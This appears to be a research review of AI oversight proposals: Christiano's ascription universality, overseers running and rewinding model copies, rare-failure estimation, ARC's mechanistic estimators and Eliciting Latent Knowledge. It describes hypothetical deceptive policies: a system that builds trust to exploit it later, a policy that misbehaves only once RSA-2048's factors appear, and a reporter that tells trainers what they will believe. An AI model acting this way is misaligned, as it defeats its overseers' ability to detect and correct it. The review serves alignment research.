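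Instead, Christiano hoped that the overseer could compare two explanations of the program's success. The first is that the numbers happen to obey the rules of probability under some reading of the rows and also happen to give good forecasts. The second is that the world tends to be as the table describes it under that reading, which would account for both facts. If the second explanation is simpler, a Bayesian will come to prefer it and then trust row 17 as well. Christiano called this discussion "pretty speculative", partly because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applied to such cases. He worried much more about opaque methods that simply work than about systems that deliberately design new methods of reasoning, since an overseer that understands the designer's reasons can use them too.

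### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Alex Zhu asked in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) whether such an overseer could keep up with Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician whose insights seemed to come from nowhere. The people in HCH have to put their reasoning into words, but Ramanujan credited his results to a family goddess. He left nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct.

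Zhu quotes a well-known story about Ramanujan solving a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a whole number plus a fraction whose denominator is itself a whole number plus a fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

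One reader thought this story made Ramanujan seem stranger than he was. The two totals are equal exactly when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying both sides by 8 and adding 1 gives (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1. This is a form of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. The continued fraction for √2 gives increasingly close approximations: 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408. Every second one, starting with 3/2, has 2n + 1 on the top and 2x on the bottom. So 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the range. The reader thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute. According to the mathematician Bruce Berndt, Ramanujan's famous remark that the taxi number 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways wasn't a sudden insight either, since he had written it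 in a notebook years before.

Ramanujan may be a poor example of alien reasoning, but Zhu's question applies to any mathematician. Zhu accepted that explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's results, but he doubted that they could reproduce the intuitions that suggested those results. He thought HCH would need to reproduce those intuitions to be universal.

Christiano later told Wei Dai that an overseer may use an intuition simply "because it works". Suppose an AI theorem-prover has an intuition like Ramanujan's. If mathematicians have checked a thousand of its claims and found them all true, the overseer can trust the next one without knowing where it came from. Running the copy then comes very close to giving the overseer what the system knows, because the run produces the claim and the copy's record is a reason to believe it.

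This stops working when the process has further beliefs that its record doesn't test. A theorem-prover's intuition might suggest a proof that people can check, along with several other facts that they can't. Christiano's worst case is a process that makes true claims to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later. Its record would be perfect, and its plan wouldn't appear in any of its outputs. To dominate such a process, the overseer has to know about the plan. Similarly, the system that designed the flawed computer might have produced a thousand excellent designs before, but the overseer couldn't learn from them what the system knew about this one.

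Dai pressed him on how much a good record can show. The process might be right in general, or only in cases that people can check. Both hypotheses predict a perfect record so far, so the record doesn't change their relative odds. Dai thought the second might keep a probability of almost 50 per cent, which would be far too high for a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly.

Christiano asked where the 50 per cent came from. He thought the general hypothesis might start with a higher probability because it is simpler. If stating the exception takes ten extra bits, we might give the hypothesis with the exception a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000. This helps, but if a scheme relied on a thousand unrelated processes of this kind, we should still expect one of them to be unreliable where nobody can check. Christiano added that such a process would probably do no catastrophic harm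 unless it was actively trying to. If so, the overseer has to find out what the process is trying to do.

### What it costs to reverse-engineer a copy

Dai had already raised a different objection in the comments under Zhu's post. He guessed that HCH would have to take the theorem-prover apart, work out how and why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. He found this plausible, but he didn't see why Christiano assumed that HCH could do it quickly. Christiano had supposed that if HCH with a budget of N can simulate a computation, HCH with a budget of kN can dominate it, where k is a small constant.

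Dai thought the overseer's work could easily grow faster than N, or even faster than any fixed power of N. An overseer might have to untangle a convoluted algorithm and develop a new theory to explain why it works. For the theorem-prover, this might be a theory of logical uncertainty, which covers what probability to give a mathematical claim before anyone has proved or disproved it. People have been working on such a theory for a long time, even though the theorem-prover could run in an afternoon.

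These growth rates give very different results for a computation of a million steps. If k is 10, dominating it takes ten million steps. If the number of steps needed grows with the square of N, it takes a trillion. If that number starts at one and doubles with every 10,000 steps of the original, it takes about 10³⁰, which is out of reach for any computer.

Christiano's plans also depended on k being fairly small. In one of them, HCH checks its own work for malicious reasoning. Suppose a computation of size N has a one in a million chance of going bad, and that this chance rises in proportion to size. If k is 10, each check is 10 times as large as the work and goes bad about once in 100,000 times. A majority vote of three independent checks fails about 3 times in 10 billion. If k is 1,000, each check goes bad about once in a thousand times and the vote fails about 3 times in a million, so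 the vote is less reliable than the work it checks.

Dai pointed out that a weaker requirement might be enough for a plan like this. HCH could flag as problematic anything it can't understand in kN steps. He didn't think Christiano was arguing for this version, which resembles Dai's earlier suggestion of giving low marks to actions whose rationale the overseer can't follow. It would catch the hidden flaw, but it would also flag every good design that was hard to understand.

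Dai also thought that if the overseer understood everything the system was doing, training would amount to writing the program by hand, but more slowly, because each adjustment to the weights would move the system towards something the overseer already understood. Developers use machine learning because it finds programs that nobody knows how to write, so an overseer that could approve only what it fully understood would probably lose out to developers who took less care.

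As Christiano's linear regression example showed, though, the overseer needs only the facts that the system knows. That reduces the resources it needs, but nobody can tell by how much without a way to separate those facts from the rest of the computation. For now, Christiano assumes that the overseer needs kN, and Dai guesses that it needs more.

### Which observer?

In the hidden-flaw example, the observer moved to 0.95 because they respected the copy's beliefs about circuits. An observer who knows nothing about circuits might see no reason to take the copy's 0.99 seriously and stay at 0.01. Both sides of the formula would then be 0.01, and the same overseer would pass the test on this question even though the flaw would work just as well.

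The test is less fragile than it sounds, because Φ can include any of the copy's other beliefs. An observer who knows even a few facts about circuits could be told what the copy believes about them, see that it is right, and begin to trust its beliefs about the flaw. Without knowing any of these facts, the observer would have nothing to check the copy's beliefs against.

Christiano accepted that his definition depends on the observer. He wrote that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his own viewpoint unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. He thought this would limit developers to claims such as "Google engineers believe that the AI they've built serves the user's interests reasonably well", and users with different beliefs might disagree. He didn't find this alarming, since it is true of any product.

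He also defended the subjective definition more directly, arguing that people work on AI safety because they have reasons to expect something bad to happen. If a technique removes those reasons, it has dealt with the problem they set out to solve, even though something bad may still happen. This is a fair point, but only up to a point, because someone who had merely stopped noticing a problem might describe it the same way.

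The dependence on the observer causes more trouble for low-bandwidth HCH, in which each person sees only a small set of safe inputs. They can't use much of what they know, so the tree lacks facts that a normal observer has, and it fails the test. We could judge it from the viewpoint of an equally restricted observer, but one reader saw no reason to trust an observer who knows less than we do. Christiano replied that you should be pretty happy if you were convinced that a version of you who didn't know much chemistry would expect an AI to turn out well, even though the AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist would have seen coming. But he agreed that nobody should have to argue in such a roundabout way, and he blamed the definition for it.

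A related objection is that the overseer must know everything the observer knows, including things that have nothing to do with the system. If the observer thinks of a random number and X is that number, the overseer can't know X and fails. A reader suggested a repair. Instead of requiring the observer to adopt the overseer's answer, we could require only that, once they have heard it, further information about the two sets of beliefs doesn't change their estimate:

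E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)]

This takes care of the random number, since nothing about the overseer or the system would help the observer guess it better than they already can. But a counterexample in the same discussion shows that the repair isn't enough. In a version with two computer chips, one safe and one flawed, the observer has installed chip B in their computer. The overseer has examined both chips and knows that chip A is flawed, but it doesn't know which one the observer installed. Let X be 1 if the installed chip is flawed and 0 if it is safe. The overseer's estimate of X is 0.5, and the observer's also stays at 0.5 because they don't know which chip is flawed. If the observer now learns that the overseer considers chip B safe, their estimate falls to 0. The overseer fails the repaired test because it doesn't know which chip the observer installed, even though it has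 missed nothing that the system knows about either chip.

Christiano thought the dependence on an observer was a side effect of how he had built the definition. He hoped a better definition would avoid it by explaining what makes a belief justified. He also warned that philosophers had worked on that question at length without producing what he needed.

### Unpredictable errors

Christiano chose the awkward name "ascription universality" partly to leave room for better definitions, and about a month later he was considering one. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger had summarised the idea in a slightly different form, in which a system's explicit beliefs must contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs *to that same system*. This version does not compare the system with other computations. Christiano noticed the difference and said that Hubinger's form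 was "probably a better approach in the long run", though harder to use in his own arguments. Geoffrey Irving, then his colleague at OpenAI, had been calling a similar property "belief closure".

Some of Christiano's later work takes up a closely related idea in pure mathematics, where the terms are clearer. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and outputs an estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π). An argument can be a proof or a looser consideration that makes some values more likely. The main principle is that G shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

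In the paper's running example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any proofs, each of the 20 digits could be anything from 0 to 9, so a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once G has proofs for all 20 digits, it reaches the correct answer, 78. Before G has any of the proofs, its estimate of its own later estimate should also be 90. If that were 85, G should already estimate Y at 85.

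A stronger property, called error orthogonality, comes closer to dominance. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets of arguments Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first bracket is the error in G's estimate of Y. In the equation, this error is uncorrelated, as far as G can tell, with any of G's estimates of other things. If it were correlated with one of them, G could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of that other estimate. The overseer of the flawed computer has a similar fault, since anyone who knew the copy's belief could use it to improve the overseer's estimate of 0.01. The comparison isn't exact, because both estimates in the 2024 equation come from the same estimator, while the overseer and the copy are separate reasoners.

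G doesn't search for arguments, so its estimates are only as sophisticated as the arguments it is given. An overseer with a copy and no bridging hypothesis is in the same position as G with no proofs. 90 is a reasonable estimate for someone who hasn't worked out any of the digits, and 0.01 may be a reasonable estimate for someone who can't read the circuit. The estimator has the full definition of Y in the first case and the full design of the computer in the second, and these already determine the missing facts.

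Christiano and colleagues also found reasons to worry about the amount of computation required. G could satisfy the simpler condition just by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. They therefore tried a more objective requirement, that G's errors be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors across a whole range of problems. They proved that computing an accurate estimator of a simple (linear) kind is #P-hard for one family of problems, which involves multiplying random quantities that follow a joint bell curve. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large Sudoku-type puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly. They suspect that computing any accurate estimator for that family is intractable, though they found that approximately accurate estimates can be quick to compute under some assumptions. The result gives a precise case in which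 removing every predictable error, even relative to a few simple predictors, appears to take far more than a constant multiple of the original computation. It doesn't settle the dispute between Christiano and Dai, because an overseer of a neural network faces different problems, and approximate answers may be good enough for it.

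## How much can an overseer learn by running, rewinding and varying the copy?

An overseer that only watches the original system sees how it handles the requests people happen to send. With a copy, the overseer can choose the requests, save the copy's state partway through a run, restart from that point as often as it likes, and record the full trace.

By running, rewinding and varying the copy, the overseer can get evidence about the stolen story that a single re-run didn't provide. Suppose the overseer asks for the story a thousand times with different random seeds, and 300 of the results contain the same 80-word paragraph. This repetition suggests that the copy memorised the paragraph, and the overseer can notice it without having heard of the book. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may also repeat phrases it hasn't memorised.

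Restarts allow more exact comparisons. The overseer can go back to the point just before that paragraph, change the heroine's name in the story so far, and let the copy continue with the same random choices. If her old name reappears two sentences later, the copy is probably following a text in which she has that name. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the change of name must have caused any difference in the results.

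With the full trace, the overseer can compare two runs value by value, and it can overwrite a value and let the run continue. Suppose it changes value number 4,118 from 1 to 0 and the paragraph disappears. The value evidently affects the paragraph, but it might mean "memorised" or "write in an old-fashioned style".

### How common can an unseen failure be?

Suppose the overseer runs the copy n times on requests drawn at random from those the system will receive, and a certain behaviour never appears. If the behaviour occurs at a rate of r per run, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn is ln 20, or about 3. The overseer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 runs, that limit is 0.0003.

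With a misbehaviour rate of 3 in 10,000, a system that answers ten million requests a day would misbehave 3,000 times a day. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to one in ten million takes 30 million clean runs. The overseer also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. If it reads 10,000 stories and doesn't notice that any are stolen, it has an upper limit only on the rate of thefts it can spot, which may be a small share of all thefts.

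The calculation also holds only if future requests resemble the sampled ones. If all 10,000 were in English, the overseer can't draw reliable conclusions about requests in Spanish. Deliberate tests have a similar weakness. AIcrowd, a platform that ran a contest on this problem with ARC in 2026, warns that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to be fooled by tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving.

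An overseer can estimate the probability of some rare failures much better by altering the copy. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a language model's weights to make the rare event more likely, then correct the estimate for that change using a technique called importance sampling.

Suppose, for example, that the original model gives a certain disastrous reply once in 100 million runs, and the variant gives it once in ten. The overseer can calculate, word by word, how likely each model is to write that reply, and finds that the original is ten million times less likely to write it. It therefore counts each sighting as one ten-millionth of a sighting. In a thousand runs of the variant, it sees the reply about 100 times, which gives an estimate of 100 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁸, the original's true rate. With the original, it would need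 100 million runs, on average, to see the reply once.

Real failures can take many forms, so the hard part is finding a variant that makes them more likely in roughly the right proportions. Yang and colleagues report that, for events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the settings where they could best verify the results. The method covers failures caused by chance variation in the model's own actions, but it isn't designed to find an unusual request that would make the model fail every time.

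### A policy that waits for RSA-2048

Christiano described a policy that testing can't expose. A system following it behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and then misbehaves. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, and nobody has announced its factors.

The system can check for the factors with a single multiplication, but an overseer would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehaviour. The copy would pass whether the overseer ran 10,000 tests or 10 billion. The 3/n limit would be correct for requests like the ones in the tests, but it would be no use once somebody published the factors, because requests could then include them.

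Knowing everything the system knows wouldn't be enough for the overseer to predict what the system will do after it sees the factors, because the system may not have any beliefs about that yet. It contains a rule whose condition has never been met, so the computation that would follow has never run, and no part of the system has chosen a target or made a plan. In the same way, someone may have no idea how they would behave if they inherited a fortune. By contrast, a system that was deliberately waiting to act would already know its plan.

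*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes up Christiano's proposal for dealing with such policies. In ordinary adversarial training, developers train a second program, the adversary, to find inputs on which the system behaves badly, and then train the system to behave well on them. Christiano's version also lets the adversary propose a "pseudo-input", which describes an input without producing it. The adversary could then propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. These descriptions need limits, because no system could pass if the adversary could propose "an input on which the system kills everyone".

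Someone still has to work out what the system would do in the situation described. A copy might make this easy if the overseer knew which internal value records that the factors are correct. It could then set that value to 1, let the run continue, and watch the misbehaviour without factoring anything. But it would have to find that value in a trace where the value has always been 0.

### Getting a secret out by rewinding

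In a precise cryptographic sense, someone who can rewind a machine can learn what it knows. The idea goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985), in which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers define proving that a machine knows a secret in terms of whether an efficient procedure, called an extractor, could get the secret out of it. Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich worked out the details in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992). Their definition resembles algorithmic knowledge, except that the procedure that produces the answer belongs to an outsider who can run and rewind the machine.

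A protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how this works. Real versions use enormous numbers, but this example uses small ones. The numbers p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2 are public. We take all powers of 2 modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1.

The machine's secret is 7. Its public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. To prove that it knows the secret, the machine goes through these steps with a verifier:

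1. The machine picks a random number r, in this case 4, and sends the commitment 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge c from 0 to 10, in this case 3.
3. The machine sends the response r + 7c modulo 11. Here 4 + 21 = 25, so the response is 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2 to the power of the response equals the commitment times the public key to the power of the challenge, modulo 23. The first is 2³ = 8. The second is 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which also leaves 8.

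The record of this run consists of the numbers 16, 3 and 3, and it reveals nothing about the secret beyond what the public key already reveals. We know this because anyone could have made up the record without the secret. They could have picked 3 for both the challenge and the response, and then worked backwards from the verifier's check to get the commitment 16. (With numbers this small, someone could find the secret from the public key by trying all 11 possibilities. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows how to do it in any reasonable time.)

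Now suppose the verifier has a copy of the machine and saved its state just after it sent the commitment. The verifier rewinds the copy to that point and sends the challenge 5. The random number is still 4, so the response is 4 + 35 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. If we write x for the secret, the verifier now has two equations, both modulo 11:

3 = r + 3x

6 = r + 5x

Subtracting one equation from the other removes r and gives x = (3 − 6)/(3 − 5) = 3/2. Dividing 3 by 2 modulo 11 means finding the number that, when doubled, leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 11. That number is 7, because 2 × 7 = 14 = 11 + 3, so the verifier now knows that the secret x is 7.

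The verifier can work out the secret only because both runs start from the same saved state. If each run started from the beginning, the machine would pick a new random number each time, and the verifier would have two equations with three unknowns.

This is a good argument for giving overseers copies. An honest verifier who only talks to the machine learns nothing about the secret, while one who can rewind it learns all of it after two short runs. The verifier doesn't have to look inside the machine, so the same subtraction would work even if the secret were scrambled and spread over a million memory cells. The verifier also gets the secret as an explicit number, which it can use for any purpose.

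The subtraction works because the verifier knows the protocol. Step 4 forces every correct response to have the form r + cx, however the machine is built. Someone who rewound the machine without knowing this would get the responses 3 and 6 but wouldn't know to subtract them.

Nobody knows of a comparable equation for language models. An overseer can rewind the copy and collect two continuations of a story, but has no formula for deriving a book's title from them. Changing the heroine's name is a crude attempt at an extractor, based on a guess about how models reproduce memorised text. A model that had learned to change names consistently would defeat it.

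Bellare and Goldreich also require the same extractor to work on every machine that passes the verifier's check often enough. A machine that doesn't know the secret can still pass by guessing the challenge in advance and preparing a fake record, which works one time in 11 in the small example. The extractor is allowed more time on a machine that does only slightly better than guessing, in proportion to 1/(P − 1/11), where P is the machine's chance of passing. For language models, researchers would first need a check that a system could pass reliably only if it knew where its story came from.

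### Predicting without understanding

An overseer may have to run a copy of the system to find out exactly what the system will write. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, make a similar conjecture to defend free will. They imagine an emotional cook called John Smith, who might make any of thousands of breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan his apartment, including his brain, and simulate it on a powerful computer inside a safe. When they open the safe, they find that the computer has correctly predicted he will make the Canadian omelette.

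Krumm and Müller ask whether the computer had to "think about John's late wife" in some sense to get the right answer. They say a process has *computational sourcehood* if attempts to reproduce its output typically succeed only by running an almost exact, step-by-step simulation of everything in it that matters. If John's decision process has this property, he could claim to be the source of his decision, because even the computer in the safe had to run a version of him to predict it.

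The physicist Stephen Wolfram had already proposed computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes have no shortcuts. Computational sourcehood also applies to slow predictors, so even a computer that took a thousand years to predict the omelette would have to go through something like John's thoughts. Krumm and Müller conjecture that this is true of most computations, but they haven't proved it and are still looking for the right way to state it. They allow for exceptions, such as a program with an obvious inefficiency that a predictor can skip.

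If the conjecture is right, an overseer that can predict the system exactly will usually contain something that corresponds to each of the system's relevant thoughts. This supports only the tempting argument's claim that the thoughts are somewhere inside the overseer. The people who open the safe learn that John will make an omelette, but nothing about his wife, even though the computer has processed his memories of her.

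Many overseers don't need exact predictions. Krumm and Müller point out that astronomers can predict a gas planet's orbit without following every molecule of gas. An overseer that wants to know how often a system will fail might find a similar shortcut.

### Estimating failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to find such shortcuts for neural networks. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true of a system's output. Each is true one time in a million, and we can tell from the system's structure that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this out by waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

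ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is based on how the program works. ARC says it has no clear definition of the word, but its usual rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose a program has about a million possible inputs, our initial estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on the first 100 inputs we try. Someone using sampling would estimate an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern would count only those 100 inputs and raise its estimate to about 0.0001. Such caution makes sense for cases like the RSA-2048 policy, which behaves perfectly on every input that anyone can try.

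The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, can do at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time. Someone could cheat by writing the answer into the explanation, so ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, using the same explanation for all of them. This requirement resembles Christiano's rule about hard work.

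The latest results come from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The task is to estimate the average output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a simple kind of neural network made of layers, when its inputs are random numbers that follow a bell curve.

The average output of a single artificial neuron can be easy to calculate. A common type outputs its input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who didn't know this formula would need to run the neuron on about 3,400 random inputs to estimate the average with a typical error of 0.01.

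In a full network, each layer mixes the outputs of the one before, so its own outputs no longer follow an exact bell curve. The algorithm keeps a summary of their distribution, including each neuron's average output, how the outputs vary together, and some higher-order "cumulants", which measure departures from a bell curve. It updates this summary layer by layer, without running an input through the network.

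For networks with 256 neurons in each layer, Wu and colleagues found that their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the algorithms started to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

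The algorithms do especially well on rare events. One of them estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,700 runs. An overseer that made 5,700 runs instead and never saw the event could conclude from the 3/n limit only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,900. ARC's team moved to these simple networks after earlier work, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, in which methods that used a model's internals also beat plain sampling.

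This result is limited because the networks have random weights, so they haven't learned anything an overseer might want to know. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. It predicts that the next step, keeping the estimates accurate as training changes the network, will be much harder. Training can create specific patterns that are far from a bell curve, and the algorithm would need "advice" about which ones to track.

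Even a random network's average outputs are hard to estimate when the network is deep. In its contest with AIcrowd, ARC offered $100,000 in prizes for better ways to estimate them within a fixed computing budget. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of methods for networks with 32 layers, describes approaches that track moments or cumulants as "closed as a competitor". That assessment may be too pessimistic, since at least one contestant still based an estimator on cumulants.

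In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano, ARC's executive director, acknowledges that this is far from working on a large language model. He imagines giving GPT-5.6 random maths problems of a simple kind. He can find out how often it solves them by running it, but he can't predict this by analysing how it works. For the most capable models, then, running a copy is still the only way to learn even something as basic as a success rate.

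Even if the method worked, people might still not understand the system. According to the Alignment Research Center, an explanation might be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would read it and output a number, such as the probability of a catastrophe, which developers could use in training. The number would still depend on the detector. If the detector couldn't recognise stolen stories, even a perfect estimate of how often it would sound the alarm wouldn't show how often the system stole.

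Inspecting a program may also reveal little, because cryptography can probably scramble code so thoroughly that no efficient reader could learn much more from it than from running it. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms in the weights, which would also help with Hubinger's worry about opaque training. But an overseer that received only a finished copy could not do this, because it would have missed the training.

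Christiano thinks it very likely that a good explanation exists for whatever a network does. He sees a less than 50 per cent chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

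## Can the overseer simply ask the copy?

If a network can answer questions, an overseer can question it instead of reading its weights. After the run, the overseer can ask the copy where the story came from. If the copy gives a title and a page number, the overseer can look up the passage and mark the story down. This works in general only if the copy can put what it knows into words and answers honestly. Honesty matters less when the overseer can check the reply, but the overseer has nothing to look up if the copy says it invented the story.

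### What is Alice thinking?

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagined a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. To do this well, the model may need a detailed representation of her thoughts. But it only outputs predicted speech, so its users can't ask it what Alice is thinking. They can only ask what she would say in various situations, which won't help much if she keeps her thoughts to herself.

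Christiano calls information accessible if people can get it by checking it themselves, perhaps using other accessible information, by transfer, or by a combination of the two. Transfer happens when the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides something else. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow by simulating all the physics might also predict next year if it runs for longer, though Christiano didn't know whether this would work. All other information is inaccessible. What your bank statement says is accessible, but how much money you really have may not be. It is also easier to find out whether an argument is convincing than whether it is correct.

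A model that predicts Alice's speech already has most of what it needs to describe her thoughts. It lacks what Christiano calls the "last mile", the machinery that would turn its internal representation into a description. An exact copy lacks this too. The story-writing model can at least discuss its stories in English, but the part of the network that produces those answers may have no connection to value number 4,118, the one that means "memorised". The copy could then say, without any intent to deceive, that the story is original, even though the evidence that it was memorised is elsewhere in the same network.

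### Two reporters with the same marks

Developers could try to supply the last mile by training the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts. Since they can't check these answers, they would have to reward the model for being right about what she says, and for being plausible and consistent about what she thinks. Christiano pointed out that a model could earn this reward by replacing every question with the question of which answer would most please the person training it. He called this the instrumental policy. It may even be easier to learn than honesty, because the model is already good at predicting how people will react and would only have to learn the substitution, without the last mile that honesty requires.

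Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from ARC, made this into a concrete research problem. In their example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a plan for operating the vault. It outputs the footage that the camera will record if the system carries out the plan.
2. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people.
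3. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it.
4. Developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"
5. They train the reporter on cases that are simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

The predictor seems to know about the theft in step 3, because it couldn't otherwise predict what the camera would show after the tampering. Christiano and his co-authors list signs of knowledge without defining it. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the theft and improves the predictor's predictions.

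They hope that training will produce a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator would find the point where the diamond is and report "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the plan and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

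Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get them all right. The two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" as follows:

| What happens | Labelled cases | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | 9,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | 900 | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, and a corner curls | 100 | No | No |
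| A thief tampers with the camera and leaves no visible sign | 0 | No | Yes |

Both reporters get all 10,000 answers right. They differ only on the last row, and people can't label those cases because they would be fooled themselves. A million more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. Labeling mistakes would favor the human simulator. If people overlooked the photograph in 20 cases, the human simulator would still match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator would match only 9,980.

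A reporter for the story-writing model has the same problem. If people label stories as copied only when they recognise the source, a reporter can score perfectly by predicting which sources people will recognise. An overseer with a copy can give either reporter all of the model's internal values, but the human simulator hardly uses them.

### Why the proposed remedies fell short

Christiano and colleagues tested their ideas in a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training would produce the wrong reporter. A single plausible counterexample defeats a proposal, even if the situation is unlikely, so a proposal that loses may still work most of the time. The researchers chose this standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail on more capable ones before anyone has time to replace it.

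Their first idea was to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that fools other people, and label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the people watching consider only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the people watching will get this case wrong, while one that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, will get it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

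AI assistants could teach people more physics. The report assumes that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope, but still finds a gap between what people would learn and what the AI knows. Training a network may take far fewer resources than acquiring the same knowledge through anything resembling science. For example, training a model that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources than training one that just predicts the fold. The assistants might then exhaust any reasonable budget before teaching people everything the predictor knows.

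A more speculative method, *imitative generalization*, skips the science and searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the footage best. In the worst case, the best picture doesn't include familiar things like diamonds, so people would make excellent predictions but not know how to label them.

The other remedies accept that the two reporters may get equal marks and try to break the tie by adding a penalty:

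| What the penalty is for | Why it should count against the human simulator | How the human simulator could win anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a model of human reasoning | Translating a big enough predictor may be more complicated |
| Computing time | It has to reason as a person would before it can answer | That reasoning may be cheap in the labelled cases |
| Using values that the predictor computes late | It has to wait for the finished footage | It may be able to tell early on what people will believe |
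| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the plan and the footage, so almost any predictor will do | It can memorise one predictor and give nonsense answers with all the others |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | It considers each case separately | It can work out which answers will look consistent |

The predictor normally has to work out where the diamond is before it can work out what the camera shows, so a penalty for using late values should favor a reporter that tells the truth. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has worked out that the tampering succeeds, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet clear whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" at this point uses less computing time than one that waits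 to find out whether the diamond is taken.

Christiano and colleagues thought their case against consistency checks was "very far from watertight", particularly if fooling the checks took more computing than answering honestly. Christiano noted in 2020 that the instrumental policy does some unnecessary work, because it computes what is true and then selects what to say. In the 2021 report, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that the problem has a solution that works in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

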